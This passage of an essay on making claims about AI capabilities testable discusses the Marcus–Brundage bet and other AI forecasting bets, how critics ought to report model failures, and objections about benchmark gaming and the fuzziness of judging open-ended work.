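9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
10. Turn mathematical proofs from the literature into a form that a computer can check

Tasks 7 to 9 allow "little or no human involvement". The systems may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The suggested limit for each task is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel that both men accept will decide, with broad discretion.

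If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage chooses. At those odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 percent confident, and for Marcus if he thinks he has at least a 9 percent chance of winning, so the terms include a warning not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Both have promised to donate the same sums if they win, so only the choice of charity is at stake. In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*).

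The bet has already shown the value of joint design. The mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original proof task, and the parties narrowed it after he discussed it with Ernest Davis, who had framed it. The system now has to convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only results that are in existing formal libraries or that it can reach with limited extra reading. The task is still very demanding because the system must get all 20 right. A system that succeeded on 95 percent of such papers would pass only 36 percent of the time.

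The scoring also limits what a win for Marcus would show. Brundage needs eight successes, including at least one of tasks 7 to 9. He would lose if a system did everything else on the list, although few people would call that system a failure. Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but they do not say what seven would show.

The bet has about a year left. Marcus wrote on September 2, 2026 that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the tasks (*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). He did not assess them one by one, and some are closer to being solved than his count suggests. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 that month is evidence for task 4, though the benchmark's small grid games are much narrower than "almost any" video game. The computer-checked proofs of 2026 are evidence for task 10, but publishing a proof doesn't require getting 20 out of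 20. On task 6, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that AI agents wrote a browser and a C compiler, but not perfectly, and the task requires code without bugs.

Task 9 will probably cause the most argument. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says it took months of extensive guidance from Alpöge. If so, the proof does not meet the condition about human involvement. Many of OpenAI's October results probably do meet it, and the judges would then have to decide whether any is paradigm-shifting.

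Marcus has also graded his own related prediction that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counts it among 16 correct predictions out of 17, writing that no system had solved more than four "or maybe any". The prediction was easy to get right because any number from zero to four would satisfy it. A grader with no stake in the result would also be more convincing.

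### What other bets add

In March 2025 Litt gave Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, three-to-one odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to produce by itself papers at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Besiroglu staked $250. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the papers must be in number theory, the AI can use up to $100,000 of computing per paper but gets no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt is the judge.

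Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Litt describes the standard in his bet with Besiroglu as "the best few papers published in 2025" and the cost as comparable to that of human experts. A typical *Annals* paper might meet Besiroglu's version of the standard but not Litt's. They had worked out the terms in posts on X, and a single agreed document would have avoided the difference.

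It has not caused a quarrel, because Litt conceded in August 2026, before any AI system had met the condition. He said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he expected it to happen very soon. He also said he had wrongly assumed that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. The models were doing high-quality work on only a small part of what mathematicians do. Conceding early was generous, but it reflects Litt's expectations, and nobody should cite it as proof that a system had passed the test.

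Economists and AI forecasters agreed on a cleaner threshold in August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), one side wins if US real GDP per person rises by at least 15 percent in one year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a crash would not count. That side has staked $60,000 against $240,000. Official statistics can settle the bet with little judging, but it is only indirectly about what AI can do. A very capable system might fail to produce such growth because of regulation or a shortage of electricity.

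Bets cost little and give both parties a reason to be precise. But they attract people with strong opinions and money to spare, and they produce only a single yes or no. The parties also need a neutral judge, as Scott Alexander showed when he announced too early that he had won his bet about images.

### What critics should report

A critic who posts a failure should include the full prompt, the model's version and settings, the date, and the number of tries. A reader can then repeat the test, and can tell a model that failed once in 50 tries from one that failed every time. A critic who doesn't remember the number of tries should say so.

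Critics should also attach dates to their claims about what AI cannot do. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that a few days before Alpöge's announcement, Metaculus's central estimate for a solution was 2035, and that a month earlier the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Both were far too late, and because they were specific, everyone can see by how much. A critic who says only that AI is nowhere near solving a problem can still say, after AI solves it, that the claim was true at the time.

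It is harder to say beforehand what a success would show. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis was "not one I’d want to meet", because jobs for mathematicians would then be "the least of our problems". Häggström also takes the proof as a warning of much more powerful systems. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess, a remarkable feat that did not generalise to much else. He had predicted in 2024 that methods relying on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields, so the comparison is more than an excuse made up afterwards. He could now name a result outside mathematics that would count against his view.

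### Four objections

Fodor warns that developers train for any test that becomes a target, and that the score then loses its value as a measure. People who practise for part of an IQ test get better at it, but their scores become worse predictors of how they will do at other things. This is a strong argument against claims about a fixed list of questions. It is weaker against the rewritten chemistry claim, which is about a population of exams written after the model's release, although testing that claim requires somebody to keep paying for new questions. The developer may train the model on as much chemistry as it likes, because a model that does well on new exams for that reason has gained some of the ability the claim describes.

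Claims about open-ended work are harder to test because people disagree about what counts as good. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) argued that "novel" and "useful" are fuzzy words, and doubted that AI would soon make an indisputable discovery. The mathematical results of 2026 contradict that forecast, but the words are still fuzzy, because a computer can check whether a theorem is true but not whether it is interesting.

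Even so, people can set rough thresholds for such work. *Hurtling through 2026* asks whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure that has at least ten hours of play and is as good as the existing game *Counterfeit Monkey*. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an employee listed parts of the job, such as analysing data and writing a publishable article about the results. AI passes if the employee would want to use the finished work after two rounds of comments from colleagues. The author gave AI a 5 percent chance of passing by the end of 2026 and a 50 percent chance by about late 2028 or early 2029. This standard is narrow because it relies on one person's taste, but the author stated it before the result. Blind judging by several people would make it more reliable.

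Developers may also refuse to reveal how they trained or tested a model. They can keep most of that secret and still meet these norms, because a testable claim describes what a user can observe and control. A competitor would learn little from the version, the tools, the number of attempts and the decision rule. A customer who can't get even these details should treat the claim as untested, and can make payment on a large contract depend on a test.

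Finally, strict rules might discourage useful informal reports. Many questions in Humanity's First Exam grew out of casual posts about silly mistakes, and most of the people who wrote those posts would not have registered a study first. So the requirements should depend on what the speaker claims. Someone who writes "it got this wrong today, on my first try" needs to give only the prompt and the version, but someone who writes "it can't count", or who sells the model to schools by claiming that it can, needs to give everything in the table.
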